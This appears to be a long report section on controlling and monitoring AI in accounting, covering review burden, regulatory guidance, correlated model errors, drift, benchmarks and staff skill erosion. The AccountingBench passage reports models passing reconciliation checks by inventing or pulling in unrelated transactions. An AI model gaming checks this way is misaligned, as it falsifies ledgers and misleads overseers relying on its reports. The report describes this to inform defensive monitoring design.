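Checking a system that is usually right is dull work that turns up few errors. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who spots 70% of errors has to check about 71 invoices to find one, which takes six hours. The average error found is a £2,000 invoice in the wrong account.

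In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a simple model of recruiters to study this problem. A correct decision on a candidate is worth 1, and careful checking always produces it but takes effort equivalent to C. Without checking, the recruiter can only use the AI's signal to estimate P, the probability that the candidate is good. Checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks candidates with an estimated 10% to 90% chance of being good and follows the AI on the rest. A more accurate AI pushes more candidates outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer of them and misses the AI's errors on the others. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions in some cases.

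He then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He took the right answers from scores on an international test of adult skills. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and he scored the recruiters on the other 32. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They also did worse on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

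The evidence for the drop in accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right yes-or-no decision 72.3% of the time working alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He notes that the two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure, for example "very pleased" against "pleased", and he doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He is more confident about the effect on time and effort.

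Collins's figures suggest that the recruiters who hurried through the work also made the opposite mistake and overruled the AI when it was right. The better AI was right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected a correct recommendation on at least one application in ten.

Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks, such as guessing someone's mathematical ability from a CV. The case for that is weaker in accounting, because an accountant can check the purchase order, whereas a recruiter with only a CV has no way to settle the question. A human check helps when it brings in evidence that the AI did not have or did not use, so Aldwick could require reviewers who overrule the AI to name the document that supports their decision.

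Accountants use these tools differently depending on their experience. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025 and studied transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that experienced accountants stepped in when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept doubtful output. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also use too few of the AI's suggestions. A blog post on the working paper, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), quotes figures linking one standard deviation more experience with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less use for accruals, which are costs recorded before the bill arrives.

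The study's favourable findings do not prove that AI improves reporting quality. Accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers used 12% more separate accounts, which the researchers took as a sign of better reporting. But these firms and accountants had chosen to use AI, and may have been better organised to begin with. An AI that spread costs across the wrong accounts could also increase the number used. A pilot experiment gives firmer evidence because it assigned the AI at random. Participants given the AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

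Auditors can go wrong by discounting good advice because a machine produced it. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis, Joe and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Some believed it came from their firm's AI system, and others from a human specialist. Those who believed it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections, particularly when the client had used fairly objective inputs. When the evidence is sound, smaller corrections leave more of the error in the accounts.

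Auditors may be reluctant to use AI partly out of pride. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers who ran experiments with highly experienced auditors concluded that those who lacked the digital skills their firms had begun to demand were reacting defensively, and that the technology itself was not the problem. Moone (2026) reports on a remedy for the same reluctance in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*. Self-affirmation usually means asking people to reflect on the values or strengths that matter to them before they face something threatening.

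Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will correct over-reliance on the AI but make under-reliance worse. Telling them where the AI goes wrong is more useful. If it miscodes one building invoice in eight and almost no stationery bills, reviewers should know both error rates. They could not tell from an overall accuracy of 98% that building invoices need closer checking.

### The 2026 UK guidance

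The FRC developed its March 2026 guidance with a working group that includes eight audit firms. The guidance is aimed mainly at the central teams that build the firms' AI tools. Aldwick does not have to follow it, but Aldwick's finance staff face much the same choices.

The guidance divides the risks to an audit into three types. The first is deficient output, either because a language model invents, omits or distorts something, reasons badly or contradicts itself, or because someone gave the system poor instructions or data. The second is misuse of good output. For example, an auditor might run a tool that finds leases in contracts, mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract, and miss an obligation that belongs in the accounts. The third is a non-compliant methodology, where the firm's manual permits a procedure that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works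 and the auditor follows the manual. For example, a tool that examines every transaction may give weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test would. A manual that doesn't account for this will overstate the strength of the auditor's evidence.

The FRC lists four kinds of mitigation for deficient output. Designers can split a task into smaller steps, make the tool cite its sources and use ordinary software for calculations. The firm can certify the tool for a particular use by testing it on normal, unusual and deliberately difficult cases, and retesting it after a significant update. It can train staff and restrict when and how they use the tool. People can also review and oversee the tool's work. A firm can rely more on some of these than others, so good test results may justify a lighter review. When staff write their own prompts, the output needs closer review because the firm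 hasn't tested those prompts.

A human in the loop can review the final output or oversee an agent by stepping in while it is still working. Oversight happens at control points, such as when an intermediate result is ready or before the agent takes a particular action. Deciding where to put these points is an important judgement.

One of the guidance's two worked examples concerns an auditor who wants to test whether a company has recorded revenue correctly. The tool picks out the riskier contracts for testing:

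1. It splits each contract into sections and gives each section a fixed label, so that later output can cite it.
2. A language model extracts wording that may point to risk. Some of it is clear-cut, such as a refund term or a contract longer than a set limit.
3. Other wording needs interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods over time. The model assesses each kind with its own prompt, and passes the case to the auditor if it is not confident how the criteria apply.
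4. A separate calculating component turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract above a threshold score and can see what produced the score.

The auditor considers whether the tool's results fit what they know of the company, and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the chosen contracts. Nobody reviews each contract's score, and the firm relies instead on its earlier tests of the tool and on the detailed work that follows. In the guidance's other example, an AI tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The imagined firm doubted that current models could summarise well enough for the auditor to skip the originals.

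In the contract example, a contract that the tool wrongly scores as safe may never reach the auditor. Step 3 relies on the model to flag uncertain results, but the FRC itself warns that these models can sound confident when they are wrong. Staying alert while testing the high-scoring contracts does little to catch errors in the low-scoring ones. Testing a small random sample of the contracts below the threshold would show how often the tool misses something.

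### The US rules

The PCAOB applies its general standards on supervision and evidence to work done with AI, so using an AI tool does not lower the standard of review or record-keeping.

In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved changes to the PCAOB's evidence standards that deal with software for analysing electronic data. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses the software to pick out unusual items, such as odd journal entries, has to investigate them rather than just file the list, and determine whether they point to a misstatement, a weak control or a risk that the audit plan missed.

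The changes also cover electronic documents that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as the roofer's emailed invoice. The auditor must test either whether the company altered the document or the controls that would prevent alterations. An AI that matches the ledger to a PDF hasn't shown that the PDF is unaltered.

### Using AI to check AI

KPMG expects companies to move from manual checks towards automated ones. A company can automate a great deal and still meet regulators' demands for human review. Both regulators require a person to decide how much checking is enough, review the work and take responsibility for it, but in the FRC's contract example, no person checks each result.

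AI cannot yet fully automate auditing. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents earned about 93% of the available marks on eight audit tasks but met the strict standard for a pass only 50% to 55% of the time. Work like that saves an auditor hours, but a person still has to find the errors in it.

A second model could find some of the errors. The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, and considers a review useful even when the same model does it with a different prompt. COSO's similar advice, described in the previous section, assumes that the models are independent. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the results of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random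 from the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes. So did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose Aldwick has a second model code every invoice, and people review only the invoices that the two models code differently. The first model miscodes 240. If the second model were wrong 5% of the time and its errors were independent of the first's, it would miscode 12 of those 240, so at most 12 errors would escape review. But suppose both models tend to miscode the same invoices, so that the second gets half of the 240 wrong and chooses the same wrong account as the first for 60% of that half. The models then agree on 72 wrong entries, which no reviewer sees.

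The comparison is still useful because it flags the other 168 errors. It also flags about 588 correct entries if the second model miscodes 5% of the invoices that the first got right. Checking all 756 disagreements takes an accountant 63 hours, and 22% of those entries are wrong, compared with 2% in a random sample.

People should also sample the invoices on which the models agree, because all the mistakes the models share are among them. There are 72 such errors in 11,244 entries, or about 0.64%. A reviewer who spots 70% of errors would need to sample about 670 entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take another 56 hours. Both checks together would take about an eighth of the team's working time for the month.

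## Monitoring and maintaining the system after it goes into use

The checks in the previous section measure how accurate Aldwick's AI is this month. By next spring, the vendor may have switched to another language model, an accounting standard may have changed, and an accountant may have reworded a prompt to fix one supplier's invoices. Any of these can cause drift, a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in the data, rules or model. A company that tests its AI only at launch can't notice drift until something else goes wrong.

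### What changes after launch

Suppliers replace models on their own timetable. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and software without special access then got an error when it called the model. Anthropic had given about six months' notice, so vendors had time to test a replacement. People who use a chatbot directly may get much less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. An accountant with a trusted prompt for writing the monthly commentary had 15 days to find out whether it worked on another model. OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers at that point, so invoice systems built on it kept working.

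Aldwick would hear about a retirement only if its invoice vendor passed the news on. COSO notes that changes by vendors may call for a duty to notify the customer or for independent verification. Aldwick should ask for a notice clause and run its own tests regularly in case the vendor forgets.

Accounting rules change too. FRS 102, the standard that most sizeable private companies in Britain use, puts most leases on the balance sheet for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. If Aldwick uses FRS 102, the change applied to it from 1 April 2026. If it rents a warehouse for £50,000 a month, the AI was right to code the March invoice as rent, but an identical invoice in April is mostly a repayment of a lease liability. A classifier trained on three years of invoices will still code it as rent, probably with a very high score. If an accountant also records depreciation and interest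 on the lease, the accounts will count much of the cost twice.

New patterns in the transactions can do the same damage. In one of COSO's cases, an AI estimated unbilled costs from each supplier's past invoices. When one supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and left out that supplier's monthly cost. The accounting team caught the omission when it compared the month's figures with its expectations, but the close took longer and the team had to make an adjustment the following month. In another case, a supplier's new contract template used unfamiliar wording for a discount, and an AI tool recorded "no discount".

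The company's own staff can also change how the system behaves. Someone may edit a prompt to deal with one awkward supplier and affect fifty others, or lower the confidence score at which the AI may post an entry because the review queue is too long. COSO calls gradual changes of this kind "threshold creep". It recommends treating prompts and thresholds like any other controlled setting, with approval before a change, a version history and a way to restore earlier versions.

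### A year of one company's books

In July 2025 Penrose, a New York team of AI researchers, published AccountingBench, a test in which models keep a company's accounts month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes the test, which used a year of a real business's financial records. Models had to close each month in turn, starting from the books they had produced the month before, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a qualified accountant.

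OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped before closing the books for even one month. Anthropic's Claude 4 models and xAI's Grok 4 continued, but the accuracy of their balances fell from more than 95% in the early months to below 85% by the end of the year. A balance sheet carries its balances forward, so a payment recorded in the wrong account in February is still there in December unless somebody moves it, and the model may use the wrong balance as a precedent for the next entry.

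The models had to pass reconciliation checks before moving on to the next month. The ones that finished did pass, but some did so by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the totals agreed. At Aldwick, this would be like posting a made-up £3,200 expense because the ledger showed £3,200 more in the bank than the bank statement did. The reconciliation would then show no difference, but the ledger would contain both the original error and a false expense.

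These models are now more than a year old, and their percentages are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would score. But the way they got past the checks still matters for how Aldwick designs its monitoring. An AI that can both post entries and see whether the reconciliation balances can post whatever entries make it balance. Aldwick should therefore count a reconciliation as evidence about the AI only if a person, or at least a separate system, explains the differences.

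### Accuracy tests in 2026

Most of the newer results come from companies that sell something to accountants or AI developers. DualEntry, whose test appears most often in the trade press, sells AI-based accounting software. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported on an early round of the test, in which the best of 19 models was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry sells roughly the "system-level controls and validation" that one of its co-founders said AI needs.

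The best score rose from 79.2% in April to 84.2% in August. By late November, DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) showed two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 91.1%. DualEntry formalised its test in October and warns against combining results from incompatible versions, so changes in the test could explain part of the rise. But xAI's Grok 4.5, the leader in August, scored 83.2% in the later table, just one fewer correct task than before, which suggests that most of the improvement is in the models.

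The test has 101 invented tasks. Each model works in a test company's accounting system, saves its answer as a draft, and does the whole set three times. Software compares the answers with fixed ones, and a model passes a task if it succeeds in at least two of the three runs. Many of the tasks are short. In one, the model is given the bank balance, the ledger balance and a deposit in transit, and has to prepare a reconciliation. A pass doesn't guarantee that every detail is right, because for most tasks a score of 0.8 out of 1 is enough.

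Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests from human experts, worked with Ramp, a finance software company, on a harder test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Nine models attempted 160 tasks at ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end. A typical task requires the model to find and read seven or eight files, and accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

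Grok 4.5 took both tests, so its results give some idea of how much they differ in difficulty. It scored above 83% both times on DualEntry's test. On Mercor's, it met 47.4% of the criteria for reconciliations and 30.2% for schedules and accruals. At Aldwick, coding a stationery bill is much like a DualEntry question, while estimating the year's unbilled costs is closer to one of Mercor's.

A model that gets a task right once may get it wrong the next time. Benchek and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. The most any model solved completely at least once was 21.5% of tasks, and the most any model solved in all eight runs was 2.6%. On DualEntry's easier test, Grok 4.7 passed 88.1% of tasks but only 74.3% in all three runs. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes most failures by the three leading models to reasoning. For example, a model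 might find a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry.

Vendors' tests of their own products need the most caution. Digits, another accounting software company, reports that its ledger classified 2,000 transactions with 97.8% accuracy, 17 percentage points ahead of the best general model. Independent accountants determined the correct answers, which makes the result more credible, but Digits chose the task and published the result. It also says it has led every benchmark it has run.

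DualEntry's latest table covers 29 models, including the current ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Mercor's paper doesn't cover the Gemini 4 or GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, and no AccountingBench results seem to have been published for any of them. So buyers know how current models do on short tasks, but not whether one could keep a real company's books for a year without its errors accumulating.

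Even a good public test would not show how well a model codes Aldwick's invoices. These results are more useful as a warning that a newer version may be better in general but worse at the one job a company uses it for. Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, reported for DualEntry that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% in August, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 75.3% and Opus 5 scored 72.3%. In the later table, GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind GPT-6 Astra, but that gap is only three tasks out of 101 and could easily be chance. The eight-task gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 is harder to dismiss.

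### The owner and the test set

COSO recommends that every AI system have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. At Aldwick this should be the financial controller rather than someone in IT, because the owner has to decide whether a change in the output is an error. COSO also advises that whoever can change the AI's settings should not approve or review its output. A team of six can manage this if the controller approves changes and one of the accountants makes them.

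The owner's main tool is a fixed set of past entries with known answers. Aldwick could choose 400 invoices and have two accountants code each one separately, without seeing what the AI chose, and then settle any disagreements. At five minutes an invoice for each accountant, the coding takes 67 hours in total. Copying the answers from the ledger would be quicker, but the AI posted most of those entries, so its old mistakes would count as correct. The vendor should not have the answers, and none of the 400 should come from the invoices used to train the classifier, because a system usually does better on examples it was trained on.

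The set should contain a larger share of difficult invoices than a normal month does. Suppose 80 of the 400 are for building work, and the AI gets 10 of those and two of the other 320 wrong. That is 12 errors, or 3%, compared with the 2% assumed for live invoices. The company should record the results for the two groups separately. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the leading model in the April round scored 92% on classification and journal entries but 50% on the month-end close. Its overall score of 79.2% does not show how much worse it did on the close.

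Some uses, such as finding duplicate invoices, need two measures. Precision is the share of flagged invoices that are duplicates, and recall is the share of all duplicates that the AI flags. If a test batch contains 20 duplicates and the AI flags 30 invoices, 18 of them correctly, its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. Poor precision wastes an accountant's time, while poor recall means Aldwick pays some bills twice. In COSO's example of an AI that monitors expenses, the AI is retrained if either measure falls below a set level.

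A fixed test set will show changes in the AI, but its entries are all old, so the monthly sample of live entries is needed to detect changes in incoming invoices. The owner can add a few of the sampled invoices to the test set each month, keeping their results separate so that results on the original 400 stay comparable. The test set's answers also have to be updated when a rule changes. If nobody updates the answers for the rent invoices after 1 April, the test will count the AI's correct use of the new lease treatment as an error.

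The owner can also watch for signs of trouble that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. COSO suggests tracking confidence scores, since a shift in their distribution may point to a problem. If 8% of Aldwick's 570 daily invoices normally score too low to post, about 46 go to the queue each day. A jump to 86 would be far outside the usual range and obvious by that evening. This monitoring is inexpensive and fast, but it would miss the rent invoices, which the AI gets wrong with high confidence scores.

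COSO distinguishes continuous monitoring from separate evaluations, which are occasional, deeper reviews that can use historical and hypothetical data, outside challengers or simulated attacks. The main reason for separate evaluations is slow drift. If accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, an error rate of 3% on the test set rises to 5.4% after a year, though no month looks much worse than the last. Comparing each result with the launch result as well as the previous month's makes the decline easier to see.

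### Setting an alarm limit

An alarm limit is the number of errors at which the owner must investigate. If it is too low, false alarms will waste the owner's time and people will start to ignore the alarms. If it is too high, the AI can get much worse before anyone reacts.

With n test entries and a normal error rate of p, the expected number of errors is np. Chance alone will move the result up and down, and the usual size of that movement is the standard deviation:

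standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

For 400 entries and an error rate of 3%, the expected number of errors is 12 and the standard deviation is √11.64, or about 3.4. A result of 15 is not unusual. A result of 24 is three and a half standard deviations above the expected number. An AI that still had its usual error rate would make 24 or more errors only about once in 800 tests, so the owner should treat this result as a clear alarm.

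With 50 entries, the same doubling is hard to tell from chance. The expected number of errors is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Doubling would mean three errors, but an AI that hasn't changed would make three or more about 19% of the time. Aldwick would investigate false alarms roughly twice a year and would learn to ignore them.

The limit should be lower than 24. If the AI's true error rate doubled to 6%, the expected result would be 24, but the actual result would fall below that nearly half the time by chance. A limit of 19 would catch the doubling in about 88% of tests. It would also raise a false alarm about once in 28 tests, or roughly every two years for a monthly test, which seems acceptable.

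Materiality determines how often to test. Based on the previous section's figures, if the error rate on live invoices doubled from 2% to 4%, the extra errors alone could become material in just over four months. Aldwick would have four chances to notice the increase before then if it tested monthly, but might have none if it tested annually.

Separate limits for each type of entry catch problems that the total hides. Suppose errors on the 320 ordinary invoices rise from two to eight, while errors on building work stay at 10. The total is 18, just under the limit, but eight errors where the company expects two would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. Types with few entries, such as leases, have the same weakness as a small test set, so the owner may need to combine several months' results for them.

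The formula assumes that Aldwick picks new test entries at random each time. On a fixed set, an unchanged system should give almost the same answers every month, and the owner can compare the results invoice by invoice. Suppose a new version makes 18 errors where the old one made 12, which is not enough to trigger the alarm. If the new version corrected one old error and introduced seven others, all on invoices with a credit note attached, the owner can see without statistics that something is wrong with how it handles credit notes. Language models can answer the same question differently, so it is worth running the old version three times to see how much its results vary.

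### Changes, rollback and retirement

In COSO's expense example, nobody can put a retrained model into use until people have tested it alongside the old one and both the control owner and the reviewers have signed off. For a change to the confidence score needed for automatic posting, COSO would similarly require approval from several people, a record of the evidence, and a check of sample entries afterwards to see whether accuracy has held up.

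A version log keeps this history in one place. Aldwick's log for the spring of 2026 might look like this:

| Date | What changed | Errors in 400 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | New lease rules apply, and the controller rewrites the answers for 14 rent invoices | 26 | Accountants approve all rent invoices |
| 20 April | Vendor adds instructions on leases | 12 | Automatic posting of rent resumes |
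| 18 May | Vendor proposes a new model | 18 | Controller refuses because of seven new errors on credit notes |
| 8 June | Vendor offers the same model with a fix for credit notes | 11 | Controller accepts, and the vendor keeps the old version ready until 8 September |

Each row of the log should also name the people who made and approved the change, and identify the exact model and prompt. COSO expects this much detail when managers rely on an AI's output as evidence that a financial control works. Accountants can also use the log to find every entry that a faulty version posted, which is the first step in correcting the accounts.

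Rollback, or going back to the previous version, is the quickest remedy when a change has made the AI worse. COSO describes a legal team whose quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update had damaged the software that reads scanned documents. The team restored the old version within 24 hours. At Aldwick, a fault that takes three days to reverse leaves roughly 1,700 more invoices to review. Aldwick's vendor serves many customers from one system and may not be able to roll back for just one, so Aldwick should ask about this before signing the contract.

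Rollback is not always possible or helpful. After Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a vendor could go back to it only if Anthropic granted a request for access. On 1 April, an older version of Aldwick's system would have made the same mistake with the rent invoices, because the rules had changed. In these cases the owner has to narrow what the AI may do alone, as the controller did by sending all rent invoices to an accountant. COSO suggests agreeing in advance on a list of common failures and the standard correction for each. Each correction then goes into a remediation log with the cause of the failure and the result of a retest.

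Aldwick will eventually replace the whole system. It makes sense to do so outside the year end and to run the old and new systems together for at least one monthly close, with only one of them able to post. Aldwick should then cancel the old system's access to the ledger, since a fraudster could use a forgotten login to post entries. It should also export the version log and test results before the contract ends. British companies generally have to keep their tax records for six years, and someone may question an old entry long after the vendor has deleted the account.

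### What regulators found and require at audit firms

Audit firms face the same problem on a larger scale, because one tool may support thousands of audits. In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest firms in the UK certify their automated tools, including those that use AI. All six had a process for testing and approving a tool before audit teams could use it, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms tracked how often staff used a tool, which helps them manage licences but doesn't show whether the audits improved.

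That finding means the firms couldn't show that the tools improved their audits, not that the tools made them worse. Measuring the effect is harder for an audit firm than for Aldwick, because an audit has no set of known correct answers to check against, and many of the errors an auditor misses are never discovered. A firm could still plant known errors in old audit files and compare how many its teams find with and without the tool. The FRC planned a further review, of eight firms, for 2026, but does not appear to have published it by late November.

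In the United States, a new standard, QC 1000, covers how audit firms manage quality. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024 and later postponed its effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026 (PCAOB, 2025). It amended the standard on 9 September without changing that date (PCAOB, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on 2 November, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026). Prickett's *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (2026) confirms that the standard still takes effect on 15 December.

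QC 1000 treats technology as one of the resources a firm needs for good audits, alongside people and methods. A firm has to obtain or develop suitable technology, and implement, maintain and use it so that its teams can meet professional standards. It must identify what could prevent that, respond to those risks, monitor whether the responses work, fix what doesn't, and evaluate its whole quality control system every year. Because the firm must maintain its technology, approving it at launch is not enough. But the standard sets no error rate, test set or retesting interval for AI, so each firm must choose its own.

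Two of the September amendments affect how a firm deals with a faulty AI tool, though none is specifically about technology. Under the first, a firm that finds a fault in one audit must now look for similar faults in other audits only if that fault left, or could have left, the auditor with too little evidence or the wrong conclusion. An AI tool that skips some contracts could easily meet that test, and the firm would then have to find every audit that had used the same version. The second amendment lets a firm consider its other safeguards when deciding whether a weakness counts as a deficiency. A firm might argue that human review would have caught the tool's errors, but that argument would be weak without evidence that its reviewers do catch them.

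## Keeping staff able to do the work without the system

Aldwick's monthly sample, test set and plans for a stoppage all depend on accountants who can code an invoice correctly without the AI. Those accountants may lose the necessary knowledge or practice while the AI does the coding, which researchers call skill erosion. This can happen even when the software works perfectly, as in the best-documented case in accounting.

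### What happened at AccComp

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. It is based on 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the company that supplied its software, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

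AccComp's services included keeping clients' records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which a company uses for years. Depreciation spreads the cost over those years. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. If a client buys a machine for €100,000 and deducts €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return in the first year, the accountant must record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. When accountants miss these differences for a few years, the mismatch is hard to trace back to its source. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

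In 2008, AccComp began using a specialised program that the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked like the tax office's form. It followed fixed rules, which the supplier updated whenever the law changed, and it worked correctly for seven years. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled copying and pasting them.

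In 2015 AccComp's senior managers moved all its accounting to a single system and removed FAMSyst. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. They had asked for extra features beforehand, but they could not list what they needed because they didn't know everything that FAMSyst did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, quotes an accountant who remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the managers had left out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences.

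AccComp had made one accountant, the "key user", responsible for keeping up with the fixed-asset rules and teaching them to the others. The key user disliked the decision to remove FAMSyst and left soon afterwards.

After the change, nobody recorded the depreciation differences. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The 2018 paper says the differences went unrecorded for two years, although the accountant it quotes remembered noticing them after one. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

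The accountants then had to relearn the work. They looked up old client records in FAMSyst and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had reached its figures. They also studied the law and wrote manuals, while the managers set up workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. The accountants' skills were not clearly improving until mid-2017, about two years after the firm gave up the software.

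### How the skills faded

The researchers explain the decline as a set of feedback loops. Accountants can lighten the burden of fixed-asset work by getting better at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. When the software is usually right, they stop worrying about it and check it less, which is called automation complacency. As they become less attentive, their skill declines and the work becomes harder to do by hand, so they depend on the software even more.

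Managers were part of a similar feedback loop. FAMSyst freed the accountants for other work, which improved the firm's performance. The managers saw no problem and didn't insist on training, so the accountants had even less reason to keep up their knowledge.

At AccComp, people paid less attention to the work, the rules and the output. They rarely looked at how the program had calculated a figure. One accountant often stopped listening during internal training because the software already applied the new rules. Accountants also sent FAMSyst's reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

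AccComp did have safeguards. Pressing F1 in FAMSyst showed the steps behind a figure, but the accountants hardly ever pressed it, and their team leader later said they should have used it more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the function may even have increased reliance on the program, because staff knew they could get an explanation if they needed one. Training was also available, but only the key user had to attend the external sessions, and nobody tested what the others knew. A busy accountant has little reason to open an explanation of a figure that has never been wrong. So if Aldwick's vendor offers a "why this code?" button, the company shouldn't count it as training unless people have to use it.

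The evidence is limited to one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They described it from memory, and nobody had measured their skills before, during or after the years with FAMSyst. According to the 2018 paper, one of the four had never done the manual work before the software arrived, so she had little skill to lose. Four people at two other accounting companies later found the researchers' model convincing, but the researchers had chosen them partly for their interest in skill erosion.

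Skill erosion also wasn't the only cause of the errors. Managers removed a program without finding out what it did, and the main expert left. A complete list of FAMSyst's functions would have exposed the missing allocations even if nobody could remember how to calculate them. The case is good evidence that a firm can lose a skill without noticing, but we can learn little from it about how often or how quickly this happens.

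Aldwick differs from AccComp because its AI makes mistakes. Checking the AI's work gives Aldwick's accountants some practice, which FAMSyst's users did not get. But Aldwick also needs the accountants' skill every month while the system is running, so losing that skill would hurt Aldwick long before any stoppage.

### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton predicted much of this in 1998 in their theory of technology dominance. The theory has eight propositions, which *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) presents alongside an expanded version.

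Four of the propositions concern when people rely on a system. Beginners rely on it more than those with some experience. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the system well and when it works through a problem much as they do. Two more propositions are that novices risk deciding badly when they use a system built for experts, and that experts should decide better when the system matches their expertise. The last two are that continued use erodes individual skills and that widespread use slows the growth of the profession's knowledge.

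The expanded version adds the idea of a skill lay-off, in which an expert who leaves cases to a trusted system gradually becomes more likely to make a novice's mistakes. This fits AccComp, where an accountant with 15 years at the firm and long experience of fixed assets was among those who struggled.

Experiments support most of the propositions about reliance, but the evidence on skill erosion is more mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study of company-wide software that found no loss of skill, and another suggesting that staff make up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the system. Knowing the system is useful at Aldwick on most days, but not when the system is down. The claim about whole professions is the hardest to test. Sutton and his co-authors accept that new systems might also lead a profession to better methods.

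### Newer evidence on AI and skill

AI usually improves people's work while they are using it, but it is much less certain whether they learn from it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the datasets with millions of records of AI use contain no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure it have about a thousand participants at most.

One such experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), used logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked, a gap of 11%. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more often. But their scores with the AI were consistently higher than their scores alone, so a manager who judges accountants by their AI-assisted work could overestimate how well they would do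 without it.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of an effect on learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the engineers with AI scored almost two letter grades lower on a quiz about the code they had just written. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding faults in code, which is similar to how Aldwick's reviewers check ledger entries. The trial was small, though, and a quiz taken minutes later can't show what happens over a year at work.

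Experienced professionals may be affected too. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of trained specialists at clinics in Poland who had become used to AI during colonoscopies, a familiar task for them. The share of AI-free examinations in which they found a potentially precancerous growth fell from about 28% before they began using AI to 22% afterwards, although something else may have changed over the same period.

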